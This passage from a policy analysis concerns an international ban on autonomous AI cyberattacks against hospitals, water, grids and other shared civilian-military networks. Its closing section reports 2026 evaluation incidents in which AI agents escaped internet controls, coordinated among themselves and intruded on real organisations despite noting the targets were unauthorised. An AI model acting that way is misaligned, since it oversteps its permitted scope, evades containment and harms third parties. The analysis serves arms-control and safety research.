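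The article's short list also leaves gaps. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian uranium enrichment plants. Article 56 does not cover these plants because they are not power stations, and neither attacker is a party to it anyway. It also would not cover a cyberattack that stopped a nuclear station's turbines without risking a radioactive release. Parties have not reliably observed the article either. Russia and Ukraine are both bound by it, but in June 2023 the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine, which Russian forces controlled, collapsed and flooded towns downstream. Each side blamed the other. The article is more useful as a model for drafting a red line on AI operations than as evidence that such rules hold in war.

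Two proposals define protected targets in ways that suit computer networks better. In one of them, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment asked the G20, a group of large economies, in 2017 to agree that states should not intentionally manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data. The agreement would protect the data wherever a bank stored it. The researchers reasoned that every major economy would suffer if people stopped trusting bank records. The New York Times had reported an earlier case of such restraint, in which American officials dropped a plan to attack Iraqi banks in 2003 because they feared wider financial damage.

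In March 2017, G20 finance ministers warned that malicious use of technology could "endanger financial stability", but the G20 did not adopt the proposed ban. The ban would also not have covered attacks that block access to banks without altering their records, as happened in Estonia in 2007. In June 2025, a group widely linked to Israel claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah, so at least one attacker apparently did not think that damaging a single bank would threaten the wider financial system.

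The other proposal is to protect the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that route traffic, translate domain names into addresses and let computers verify each other's identity. The Dutch government promoted the idea. In November 2017, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts, called on states and private actors not to intentionally and substantially damage the core's general availability or integrity. The UN experts adopted part of this wording in 2021, when they listed "technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as an example of critical infrastructure, but they did not use the term "public core".

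National lists protect the internet's technical core poorly because each state designates systems within its own jurisdiction. The EU directive, for example, covers companies that translate internet names into addresses but excludes operators of the root servers at the top of that system. A ban should therefore name the core explicitly. Attacking it would also hurt most attackers, which should make states more willing to accept the ban.

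### Two objections to lists

Naming some targets as protected may seem to permit attacks on the rest. When a draft of the first OEWG report emphasised threats to health, finance and elections, the United States warned in written comments that identifying specific sectors "carries some risk of giving precedence to certain issues over others" and might unintentionally undermine the other 2015 norms. In June 2021, three months after the OEWG adopted its report, Biden gave Putin his list of off-limits targets, and Republican critics asked why any American target should be open to attack.

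At least one criminal group has used such a distinction to excuse an attack. In 2021 the ransomware gang BlackMatter promised on its website to spare critical infrastructure, then attacked NEW Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa. The cooperative's negotiators argued that it was part of the food sector, one of the 16 sectors that the United States lists as critical infrastructure. The gang replied that the cooperative did not qualify. It would probably have attacked anyway, but the episode shows how an attacker can excuse an attack by claiming that the target falls outside the protected class.

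The UN experts added that giving these examples does not mean they condone attacks on anything else, so that states would not treat unlisted targets as permitted. A red line on autonomous AI cyberattacks needs a similar sentence. An older model is the Martens clause of the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare, in which governments stated that international law still protected people in situations the written rules did not cover.

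A disclaimer that omitting a target from the list does not permit attacks on it works best where another rule already protects that target. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does not list chemical plants, but the law of armed conflict still forbids attacking one unless it is a military objective. In peacetime, governments disagree about whether brief disruption breaks any law, so an attacker can more plausibly treat a target's omission as permission, and a disclaimer only partly solves the problem.

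The other objection is that a published list may help attackers choose targets. The idea of critical infrastructure partly began as a way of doing this. According to the Congressional Research Service, British and American theorists between the world wars speculated that bombing an enemy's industrial infrastructure could win a war with few resources. During the Second World War, Allied planners struggled to work out which sites the German and Japanese war economies could not do without. A government that publishes a ranked list of its most important facilities would help its enemies identify such sites.

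Publishing the categories of protected targets tells attackers little. The EU's annex and the American list of sectors are already public, and attackers already know that hospitals matter. More specific information is dangerous, such as which substation has no replacement or which server runs a city's pumps. The White House therefore publishes the sectors but keeps secret its list of organisations whose disruption could cause nationwide harm. Kastelic recommends that governments share their definitions and designations with each other, but warns that lists of individual assets are sensitive.

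India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities in confidence, which shows that rivals can share sensitive information. A cyber list would be harder to share because a reactor is already visible from space, whereas a network address or equipment model could help someone break in. AI agents increase that risk, since an agent given a list of addresses could test every one within hours. It is probably safest to publish the protected categories and share facility details only with the other parties, and only where those details don't reveal a way in. Protected systems would still need some marking that an agent could recognise, which could also help attackers find them.

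### A short list or a long one

The case for a long list is that infrastructure is interdependent. A hospital needs electricity, water, telephones and deliveries, so a ban that protects only the hospital may not keep it open. Failures can also spread between countries. In November 2006, a fault in the German grid cut power in 20 countries and affected about 15 million households, according to Kastelic. The fault was not an attack, but an attack could cause outages that spread the same way. A long list also gives more governments protection for sectors they care about, such as tourism, which Mauritius treats as critical.

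But a long list is a poor basis for a rule without exceptions. Each added sector contains targets that some government wants to spy on or disrupt, which gives that government a reason to refuse the ban or to sign it and then ignore it. Biden's list would have made almost any significant operation against the United States a violation. If violations are routine, a state that attacks a hospital can dismiss that as just one more. Kastelic advises governments to limit the definition of critical infrastructure to what is "truly vital", mainly because protecting many sites is expensive. The advice applies even more strongly to a ban, because a state that agrees never to attack a target cannot make an exception later.

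National lists also tend to grow. Johnson reports that American companies designated as critical get free security services and threat intelligence, and that the space and cloud-computing industries have both sought designation. In August 2026 the non-profit group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI, including the leading models, their data centres and the chips they run on. There is a reasonable case for this, since Iranian drones have already attacked Amazon data centres. But if a ban adopted each state's own list, the United States could place its AI companies off limits to foreign AI agents without other states' agreement. A shared list that could be changed only by agreement among the parties would prevent this, but updates would be slower.

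A short list should begin with services whose interruption could kill people quickly and which governments gain little by attacking. Hospitals and drinking water are the strongest candidates, followed by the safety systems of nuclear power stations. Nuclear command systems also belong on the list, because an attack on them could lead a government to believe that a nuclear strike was coming. Disrupting the internet's technical core would threaten lives less directly, but most states depend on it and few would benefit from breaking it.

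Power grids are the hardest target to decide on. A long blackout in winter can kill people, and leaving out electricity weakens the protection of everything else on the list. But states have repeatedly attacked grids or prepared to, and an absolute ban that major powers reject would protect nobody. If drafters cannot get grids onto the list, they could still seek a weaker rule that requires a person to approve each attack on a grid. The ban could then stay absolute for the short list of targets, and grids would have some protection against an AI agent acting on its own.

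## Networks that serve civilians and armed forces at once

Dual-use networks serve civilian and military users at the same time. The grid that powers a hospital often supplies an army base too, and fibre cables, satellites and data centres are often shared in the same way. The law of armed conflict permits an enemy to attack some of this equipment in wartime. A ban on attacks by AI agents that covered this equipment would therefore forbid some lawful attacks, but a ban that exempted equipment with military uses might protect very little.

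### How far armed forces rely on civilian networks

The best figures on electricity come from the United States. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed the 34 assets that the Pentagon ranked as most critical to its missions. All 34 needed electricity continuously, and 31 relied on commercial grids as their main source. Between 2006 and 2008, 24 of the 34 had power disruptions, some lasting up to a week.

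Figures for communications are rougher. By a widely quoted estimate, commercial satellites carried about 80 percent of American military satellite traffic in the 2003 Iraq war. Lawyers also often cite an estimate that 98 percent of US government communications travel over civilian networks, but it dates from about 2010 and covers the whole government, not just the armed forces. In Ukraine, officials told The New York Times in 2023 that the army, hospitals, businesses and aid organisations were using more than 42,000 terminals of Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service.

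*International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2022) describes dual-use targets as common in conventional war but "pervasive in cyberspace". Cloud computing has added to the overlap between civilian and military use. Armed forces now collect more sensor data than their own servers can process, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), so they rent capacity from companies whose data centres may also serve hospitals.

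### When a shared network becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I defines a military objective in two parts, and an object must satisfy both. States outside the treaty, including the United States, accept this definition as customary law.

1. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship qualifies by nature. A power station or a cable has no military nature, so it normally qualifies through its present use, or through its purpose if there is reliable evidence that the enemy intends to use it.
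2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Economic damage or pressure to negotiate does not count.

An object's status can therefore change. A telephone exchange that carries an army's orders may be a military objective today and a civilian object next month, if the army moves its traffic elsewhere and does not plan to use the exchange again.

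According to the majority view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, military use can turn shared infrastructure into a military objective, however many civilians also depend on it. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* gives the example of a power plant that supplies a command post. The plant contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes.

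The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, applies the same definition more strictly. Its *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* stresses that the object needs a close connection to the fighting and that military use alone is not enough. The American military manual, by contrast, does not require the contribution to be "direct" or "proximate".

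In CCDCOE's *Scenario 29*, an enemy takes control of the chlorine valves at a drinking-water plant that supplies both a capital city and army camps. The enemy then shuts down a wastewater plant that had been keeping clean a river from which the soldiers drew water. *Scenario 29* concludes that the drinking-water plant was a military objective because it piped water directly to the soldiers, but that the wastewater plant remained civilian because its contribution was too indirect. The attack on the drinking-water plant was still unlawful, since poisoned water could not be confined to the camps.

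If an attacker is unsure, most authorities require it to presume that a normally civilian object is still civilian. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* records that France accepts this presumption for computer systems and has expressly rejected the Tallinn experts' formula, under which the attacker need only make a careful assessment before deciding.

Two further rules apply once an object qualifies as a military objective. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose methods that reduce civilian harm. Disabling a power plant for a few hours may satisfy the rule of precautions where destroying it would not, which is one reason some lawyers welcome cyber operations.

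*Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict* (Morais Figueiredo, 2026) finds a growing consensus that attackers must consider foreseeable knock-on effects, such as a clinic losing water because a pumping station has lost power. But there is no agreement on whether attackers of shared infrastructure must also count the loss of the target's own civilian functions. The ICRC holds that they must. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the United States and Israel treat an indivisible shared object as entirely military, so they do not weigh harm to its civilian parts separately.

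American statements on cyber operations fit that division less easily. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that parties to a conflict would need to consider "the harm to the civilian uses of such infrastructure" when assessing proportionality. A drafter could quote this to American negotiators, although it is old and the Pentagon's lawyers may not feel bound by it.

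### Whether one part of a network can be judged separately

An attacker has to judge each object rather than the system it belongs to. The ICRC considers it unlawful to classify a whole electricity grid or communications network as a military objective. Giorgou and Zeith (2023) explain in *When the lights go out* that a grid consists of physically separate pieces, such as power plants, substations, transformers and control centres. If one substation supplies an air-defence radar, that substation may be a target, but the others are not.

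Lawyers disagree about whether a single object with both military and civilian uses is a target as a whole. Just Security contrasts a fuel depot, where only the tanks that hold military fuel are targets, with a warehouse that has military equipment in one corner. Most lawyers consider the entire warehouse a military objective. A minority, whose view the article supports, would limit the target to the military corner if the attacker can identify it and hit it alone.

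The minority view suits computers better than buildings. A drone that hits a data centre is likely to burn civilian and military servers together, but an intruder can sometimes delete one customer's files without affecting anyone else's. If the law treats the whole centre as one object, that precision makes no difference at the first legal stage, which is deciding what counts as a target.

States also disagree about whether data counts as an object under international humanitarian law. Israel and Denmark hold that only tangible things are objects, while Germany, France and others extend protection to civilian data. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) considers a data centre that runs military simulations. If data is not an object, the servers and the building can be military objectives but the simulation software cannot. The reading that gives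 civilian data less protection therefore also shifts attention from the software to a larger, physical target.

The parts of a power grid are easy to tell apart, but the effects of attacking one are hard to contain. Giorgou and Zeith note that many cities depend on a few upstream plants or high-voltage lines, so a failure there cuts off everything downstream. An agent that attacks the right substation could therefore still cut power to a hospital.

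### Whether switching something off is an "attack"

Proportionality and most of the precautions apply only to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Cyber operations often disable a system without breaking anything, and states disagree about whether that is violence.

Biggio and Kastelic examined governments' published positions on international law and cyber operations. Only 24 states had mentioned the notion of attack. Six of them leaned towards counting an operation as an attack only if it causes physical harm, 12 were willing to include some operations that cause none, and six had left the question open.

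Israel gives the clearest version of the narrow view, under which disabling a system is an attack only if physical damage causes the loss of function or is expected to result from it. For example, cutting the power at a military airfield counts if an aircraft is likely to crash as a result. France considers an operation an attack if the targeted system no longer provides its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Japan includes operations that stop medical institutions from functioning. The ICRC also counts disabling a computer network as an attack.

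These counts depend partly on how each state's position is interpreted. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and place it near the narrow view, whereas CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states with the wider view. The Tallinn experts were also divided, but most accepted loss of function as damage if restoring the system meant replacing physical parts.

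Suppose the army and the ambulance service use the same telephone network, and an operation shuts it down for two days. On both the wide and the narrow view, the attacker must weigh any deaths and injuries it expects among people who cannot call for help. On the narrow view, an attacker that expects no physical harm, only lost services, has no duty to weigh those losses. It must still direct the operation at a military objective and, according to the ICRC, take constant care to spare civilians, though the United States does not accept that last duty as customary law.

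In July 2026 the ICRC asked states in the UN's Global Mechanism to focus on this problem of non-physical damage. Drafters can avoid the problem without waiting for states to solve it, by leaving out the word "attack" and forbidding AI agents to disable, degrade or alter a protected system. Otherwise, a government that counts only physical damage as an attack could sign a ban on attacking hospitals and still let its agents lock hospital records.

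### How far governments stretch the category

Much of the recent criticism concerns bomb and drone attacks, but it is relevant to a cyber ban because any exception for military objectives would use the same definition. The United States reads that definition more broadly than most states do, to include objects that help sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities whose exports pay for the fighting. Most governments and commentators reject this reading because it would make nearly every productive business in a country at war a possible target.

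During the 2026 war with Iran, President Trump threatened to destroy every power plant and bridge in the country. His ambassador to the UN, Michael Waltz, defended the threat on television, arguing that infrastructure with a history of "dual military purposes" was a legitimate target. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* accepts that a bridge the army is using will usually qualify, even if most of the traffic is civilian. But it finds that no category of infrastructure qualifies as a whole. An attacker would have to identify the military advantage of destroying the tenth power plant, or one in a remote area with no significant military use.

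In July 2026 Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries, killing eight workers. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. If that was true, they were probably military objectives, although the attacks still had to be proportionate. If they only stocked electronics that the army might one day buy, they were civilian. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system throughout the war and, according to Just Security, no longer even pretends to limit itself to military targets.

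Just Security's *Beyond the Vanishing Point* (2026) argues that belligerents treat the label "dual-use" as a carte blanche to attack, sometimes applying it only afterwards. This is a fair criticism of how governments use the term, but the definition itself is still useful, and the same article relies on it to explain why many of these attacks are unlawful. The criticism also suggests that a ban will be weak if each attacker can decide in secret that a target has become military.

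Some objects, such as nuclear power stations and dams, keep extra protection even when they meet the definition. Article 54 of the same protocol also protects things that civilians need to survive, including drinking-water installations. Giorgou and Zeith add that this protection can extend to the energy equipment a waterworks depends on. The United States does not accept every part of Article 54 as customary law, but it supports the ban on starving civilians as a method of warfare.

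Hospitals have the most developed protection. They lose it only if someone uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside their humanitarian function, and then ignores a warning that allows reasonable time to stop. Even then, patients and medical equipment not involved in those acts remain protected. After a decade of attacks on hospitals, *Attacks on the medical mission* (Maon, 2026) warned against "permissive interpretations" of these exceptions.

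### Viasat, 2022

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled much of KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukrainian forces were among its users. That May, Britain, the United States and the EU blamed Russia for the attack, and Britain said the Ukrainian military was believed to be the main target.

According to Viasat, the intruders got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, then reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent ordinary management commands to large numbers of modems at once, overwriting data in the modems' memory so that they could no longer connect. Thousands of customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. In 2023 the company put the number of lost modems at 40,000 to 45,000.

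The German turbine manufacturer Enercon also lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, because of the outage. The turbines switched to automatic operation and kept generating electricity, but technicians could no longer adjust or restart them remotely. Reconnecting most of them took until April.

How much of its communications the Ukrainian army lost is uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior cyber official, first spoke of a huge loss at the start of the war. He later explained that the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite service as a backup. Still, the attackers only needed to expect a definite advantage when they acted, and cutting an army's backup communications on the morning of an invasion could well provide one.

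That reasoning covers a modem in a Ukrainian command post, and perhaps the system that managed the network, but not a modem in a French farmhouse or at a German wind farm. The attackers sent their commands to military and civilian modems alike, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each object. Russia could argue that the network was a single military objective and that the lost connections were incidental. Even on that argument, Russia had to weigh the civilian harm if the operation was an "attack".

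Whether the operation against Viasat was an attack depends on whether loss of function is enough without physical damage, which governments dispute. Viasat found no physical damage to the modems and said that a factory reset could restore them, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online quickly. A government that requires physical damage could deny that the operation was an attack, though on the French view it clearly was one.

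The attackers hit a consumer section of KA-SAT, and Viasat reported no effect on the government users it served directly. An agent could not have worked out from the label "consumer" or "government" who was behind a particular modem, and the wind farms would have been even harder to notice. As with the Polish wind farms, a rule that protected only electricity generation might miss this case, so it would also have to cover the remote systems operators use to control turbines.

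### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, 2026

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. People in the Emirates could not use some banking and delivery apps, and services there were still disrupted ten days later.

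These attacks used drones rather than cyber operations, but they raised the same question about shared infrastructure. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that this reverses the order the law requires, since an attacker must establish a target's military role before striking.

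Nobody has shown publicly that any armed force was using these centres. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but its rules generally require contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. If the centres had no military use and no firm prospect of any, the strikes were unlawful. If they were running software for American operations, they were probably military objectives, and the dispute would be about the harm to banks and other civilian users.

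Outsiders can seldom tell which customers a cloud company hosts in which building, and a military's data may be stored in another country. An Israeli military unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. An AI agent that traced those files to their servers would have reached a data centre in a country that was not at war.

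### Five ways to draft the rule

The choices are easiest to compare using a hypothetical case in which a group of data centres hosts both a hospital's patient records and the software an army uses to select targets. The army's country is at war, and its enemy wants to send an AI agent to disable the software.

**Exempt military objectives.** The draft could ban autonomous operations against listed targets "unless they are military objectives". Most armed forces could accept this, including those of the United States and Israel, because they could still do anything the law of armed conflict now allows. But the data centres would probably lose protection as soon as the army moved in, and so would many power stations and telephone networks. In wartime the ban would add almost nothing to existing law, and it would leave a difficult legal judgement to the attacker or even to the agent. If drafters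 choose this exception, they should expressly limit it to armed conflict. Otherwise a government could declare a foreign grid a "military objective" in peacetime, when the laws that allow attacks on such objectives do not apply.

A rule that **protects the function** would cover the civilian service but not the equipment. The agent could delete the army's software but could not interrupt the hospital's access to its records. France, Germany and other states that already count lost services as harm might accept this, and so might armed forces that are confident they can attack precisely. The wording could borrow from Article 54, which focuses on what an object provides to civilians.

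This choice suits cloud services better than electricity, where one switch may serve both civilian and military users. Like any rule that protects a service, it also depends on the attacker knowing which systems the service needs, and Schmitt warns that defenders may hide this. The agent's operators might not learn that the hospital and the army shared a login service until both had lost it. Because a breach would depend on the attack's effect, the rule would also lose some of the certainty that makes a ban by target attractive.

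One option is to protect a few classes of system absolutely, so that an agent may never disable or alter them, even if soldiers also use them. Governments that accept the existing restrictions on attacking hospitals and drinking water would give up relatively little by including them. Nuclear command systems are military by nature, so any exception for military objectives would remove them from the ban entirely.

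It is hard to define where a protected system ends. A ban that covers only a hospital's own records would still let an agent shut down the data centre that hosts them, while one that covers everything the hospital depends on would also protect army software in the same data centre and much of the power grid. A workable middle position is to cover the hospital's systems wherever they are hosted and to forbid operations on shared equipment that would foreseeably disable them. This introduces some of the uncertainty of protecting systems by function, but only for a short list of services.

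The ban could require governments to keep military systems off networks that serve hospitals and other protected users. The law of armed conflict already requires parties to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks. In July 2026, the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* asked states to separate military from civilian infrastructure "to the extent feasible". South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and Just Security reports that when North Korea attacked it, civilian data and services were unaffected. Amazon also makes self-contained data centres for the Pentagon.

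Many states would support such a duty if it kept the word "feasible". Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power it could not get from state-owned centres alone, and poorer countries may be unable to pay for separate networks. Almost no state could run separate national grids. A state might also prefer to leave its army's software among civilian customers, where an enemy would find it harder to attack. As a fallback, Just Security suggests keeping military software out of data centres that host health or banking data. Separation would reduce the number of hard cases but would not settle what an agent may do when it meets one.

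One option is to require an AI agent to stop at any network shared by civilians and armed forces, so that a person can decide whether to go on. That person could consider a hospital on the network, look for another way to disable the target software, or cancel the operation. The United States and China have both endorsed human control in general terms, so this may be the easiest rule for them to discuss. The ICRC also insists that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful.

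As with other rules of this kind, approval could become a formality. Schmitt expects armed forces to rely less on people as cyber operations become faster, and to describe human involvement as infeasible when it would make them miss an opportunity. The rule also works only if the agent recognises that a network is shared. If it mistakes a civilian data centre for a purely military one, it will not request approval.

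No single rule works well for both hospitals and power grids. The most defensible draft would extend the human-approval rule for power grids to every shared network outside the short list of targets that are banned outright. Any attack a person approved would still have to meet the requirements of proportionality and precautions. A duty to separate military from civilian systems could support both the approval rule and the outright ban. Exempting all military objectives would make the ban easier for states to sign, but it would remove protection from the networks that armed forces most want to attack.

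### Would absolute protection give armies a place to hide?

If an AI agent may never attack a hospital's systems, an army has a reason to put its own servers there, which is a serious problem for an absolute rule. The law on hospitals deals with this by letting protection lapse after a warning, but a red line has no such exception. Waltz accused Iran of a similar tactic, hiding military equipment in hospitals and schools.

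An army would gain only a limited advantage by hiding its systems this way, however, because the ban would apply only to AI agents acting on their own. An enemy that found a command server inside a hospital could still use human hackers, or even a physical attack, where the law of armed conflict allowed it. The army would have protected its server from autonomous AI attacks while exposing patients to the other kinds. The army might also be breaking existing law. In the same 2012 speech, Koh said that states must not use civilian infrastructure to try to make military objectives immune from attack, including in cyberspace.

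This reply weakens as armed forces come to depend on agents. If AI systems eventually carry out nearly all cyber operations, a ban on using them will in practice rule out most cyberattacks on the hidden server. That would leave physical attack, which could be worse for the patients than a careful cyber operation. Drafters should therefore make it a separate breach to place military systems inside a protected network, and give the other side a way to demand their removal. That breach should not cancel the network's protection. Under existing law, one side's use of human shields does not release the other from its duties to civilians, and if an allegation of abuse were enough to end the protection, an attacker could escape the ban simply by making one.

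The definition of the protected class can reduce the incentive further. If the ban protects "systems used for medical care", it does not cover a military server in a hospital basement. An agent could act against that server as long as it did not alter or disable anything medical. It might have to pass through the hospital's network to reach the server, so the draft must specify whether passage alone is forbidden. Forbidding it is safer for patients, since an agent can break things on the way, but it gives the hidden server more protection.

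Nuclear command systems are harder to deal with because some already support both nuclear and conventional forces. Some satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also support conventional operations, and some Chinese missile units have weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Protecting their communications would shelter some conventional forces even if no state moved its servers to gain protection. Nuclear powers may still accept this to reduce the risk of a false alarm.

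## Whether an AI agent can recognise a protected target

A ban on attacking hospitals works only if the agent, or whoever launches it, can tell which systems belong to a hospital. A pilot can often recognise a hospital from the building or the red cross on its roof, but an agent has to infer what it is attacking from network addresses, names and the replies of other software alone.

### What an agent sees from inside a network

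Once an agent controls one computer, it can usually find others on the same network and learn a little about each. It sees the computer's address, the programs that respond when it connects, the name an administrator gave the computer, and perhaps a login page. If it can open files, it may also find emails, manuals or a network diagram.

An AI agent often cannot tell which organisation uses a machine, because organisations rent their equipment. The public record for an internet address usually names the cloud or telephone company that provides it, not the hospital that uses it, and the provider may give the address to another customer next week. The machine's function can be just as unclear. A server called SRV-014 that runs a common database might hold a hospital's drug orders or its canteen menus.

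Downstream dependence is the hardest to see, because the system may hold no record of it. A telephone company's time server contains no sign that a waterworks sets its clocks by it, so an agent that attacks the server may discover the link only after breaking it.

Defenders also deliberately mislead intruders. Some set up decoys that imitate a waterworks so they can study attackers. An agent that spares a decoy does no harm, but some utilities also remove identifying names from their real equipment, which makes it harder for an agent to recognise and spare it.

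The people who launch an agent may have much more information than it does, from spies, maps and months of preparation. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, argued that states generally know the foreseeable effects of an offensive operation in advance and can design the software to stay within the law. He was more worried about automatic counter-attacks, which would need complex legal and factual judgements on the spot. This distinction suits software that follows a fixed route, but an agent that chooses its own route will reach systems its operators never studied, so even a planned attack may require such judgements.

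### Forbidden targets or permitted targets

An operator can give an agent a list of systems it must not touch or a list of the only systems it may touch. With a forbidden list, the agent may go ahead when it cannot identify a system, so a protected system that nobody listed gets no protection. An agent with a permitted list has to stop in that situation, and the usual result of an omission from the list is that the operation fails.

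Stuxnet is the best-known example of malicious software whose code specified what it was allowed to damage. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and the United States and Israel reportedly built it to disrupt uranium enrichment at Natanz in Iran. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, but Stuxnet altered equipment only where it found Siemens control software and a particular arrangement of motor drives that matched the centrifuge halls at Natanz. On other computers it only tried to spread, and nobody has reported physical damage outside Iran.

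Stuxnet did narrowly targeted damage, but it also entered systems outside its target. Siemens learned of infections at more than a dozen industrial plants unconnected to Natanz, and a ban on access to protected systems might have covered those intrusions. Stuxnet's check for its target also depended on detailed knowledge of one installation, which an attacker will seldom have. Even an attack that hits only its intended target may hit a protected one. India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement, for instance, put enrichment plants off limits.

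A permitted list can also contain mistakes, such as an address that now belongs to a clinic, and it doesn't stop a commander from listing a hospital. The ban's forbidden classes should therefore limit what people may put on the permitted list before launch, and the permitted list should limit what the agent may attack after launch.

### What small error rates add up to

Suppose an agent with no list of permitted targets can reach 10,000 systems, of which 200 are protected. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts systems into protected and unprotected, which correctly identifies 95 percent of the protected systems and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others. These rates are invented, but they would be good for a task with so little information available.

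| | Flagged as protected | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected systems | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other systems | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

The classifier misses 10 protected systems. Of the 484 flags it raises, 294 (61 percent) are false. Most flags are false even though the classifier is usually right, because unprotected systems outnumber protected ones by 49 to 1. If only 20 of the 10,000 systems were protected, about 94 percent of the flags would be false. An operator who keeps seeing false alarms will be tempted to make the classifier less sensitive, and it will then miss more hospitals.

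Missing these 10 systems causes harm only if the agent acts on them. If the agent disabled 100 of the unflagged systems at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the 10 would be about 10 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because agents look for valuable systems, and protected systems are often valuable.

The risk also grows with the length of an operation. If each step has a 1 percent chance of disturbing a protected service, the chance of at least one disturbance over 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. This assumes the steps are independent. The figure is lower if the same few systems cause most of the disturbances, but a test that misses those systems will make the agent look safer than it is. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, a model took almost 1,900 actions. Over that many steps, even a 1 in 10,000 risk per step gives about a 17 percent chance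 of at least one disturbance.

### Agents that entered the wrong systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult hacking exercises got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning, in which it called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and the company an unrelated external service, but added "Yet goal solution." Another agent paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. The first two agents had recognised that the target was probably out of bounds, but the intrusion continued.

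Nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) drew on a review of 141,006 test runs, and the company later found a fourth incident. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error, and set no limits on where it could search. The mistakes about targets took different forms:

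- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find what it needed on its fictional target, so it looked for other systems belonging to the same company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked it, in four separate runs.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It scanned neighbouring addresses and treated unrelated organisations' systems as targets meant for other contestants.
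- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It had not chosen that company, so no check on a chosen target would have helped.

In a later, more detailed assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unaltered replays. Adding a registration record for a long-established business made almost no difference, since the model already described the company as real. A notice on the company's system denying access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining cases involved reading rather than tampering. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero. These results suggest that a marking would work better if it prohibited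 access than if it only identified the target, for example as a hospital.

Context also affected whether the model recognised real systems. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged in its reasoning that the systems were real for only about 1 percent of its actions. Otherwise it kept describing the internet as a simulation or ignored the question. A classifier that scores 95 percent on separate examples could therefore do much worse in the middle of an operation, when the agent has already committed to a plan.

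Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It withdrew much of that defence after the replays, and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) put more of the blame on preventable weaknesses in the test environments. The models were also running with relaxed safeguards. An armed force would presumably give its agents better instructions, but it would also send them into networks full of misleading information. Agents could therefore form false beliefs about a target outside badly built tests too.

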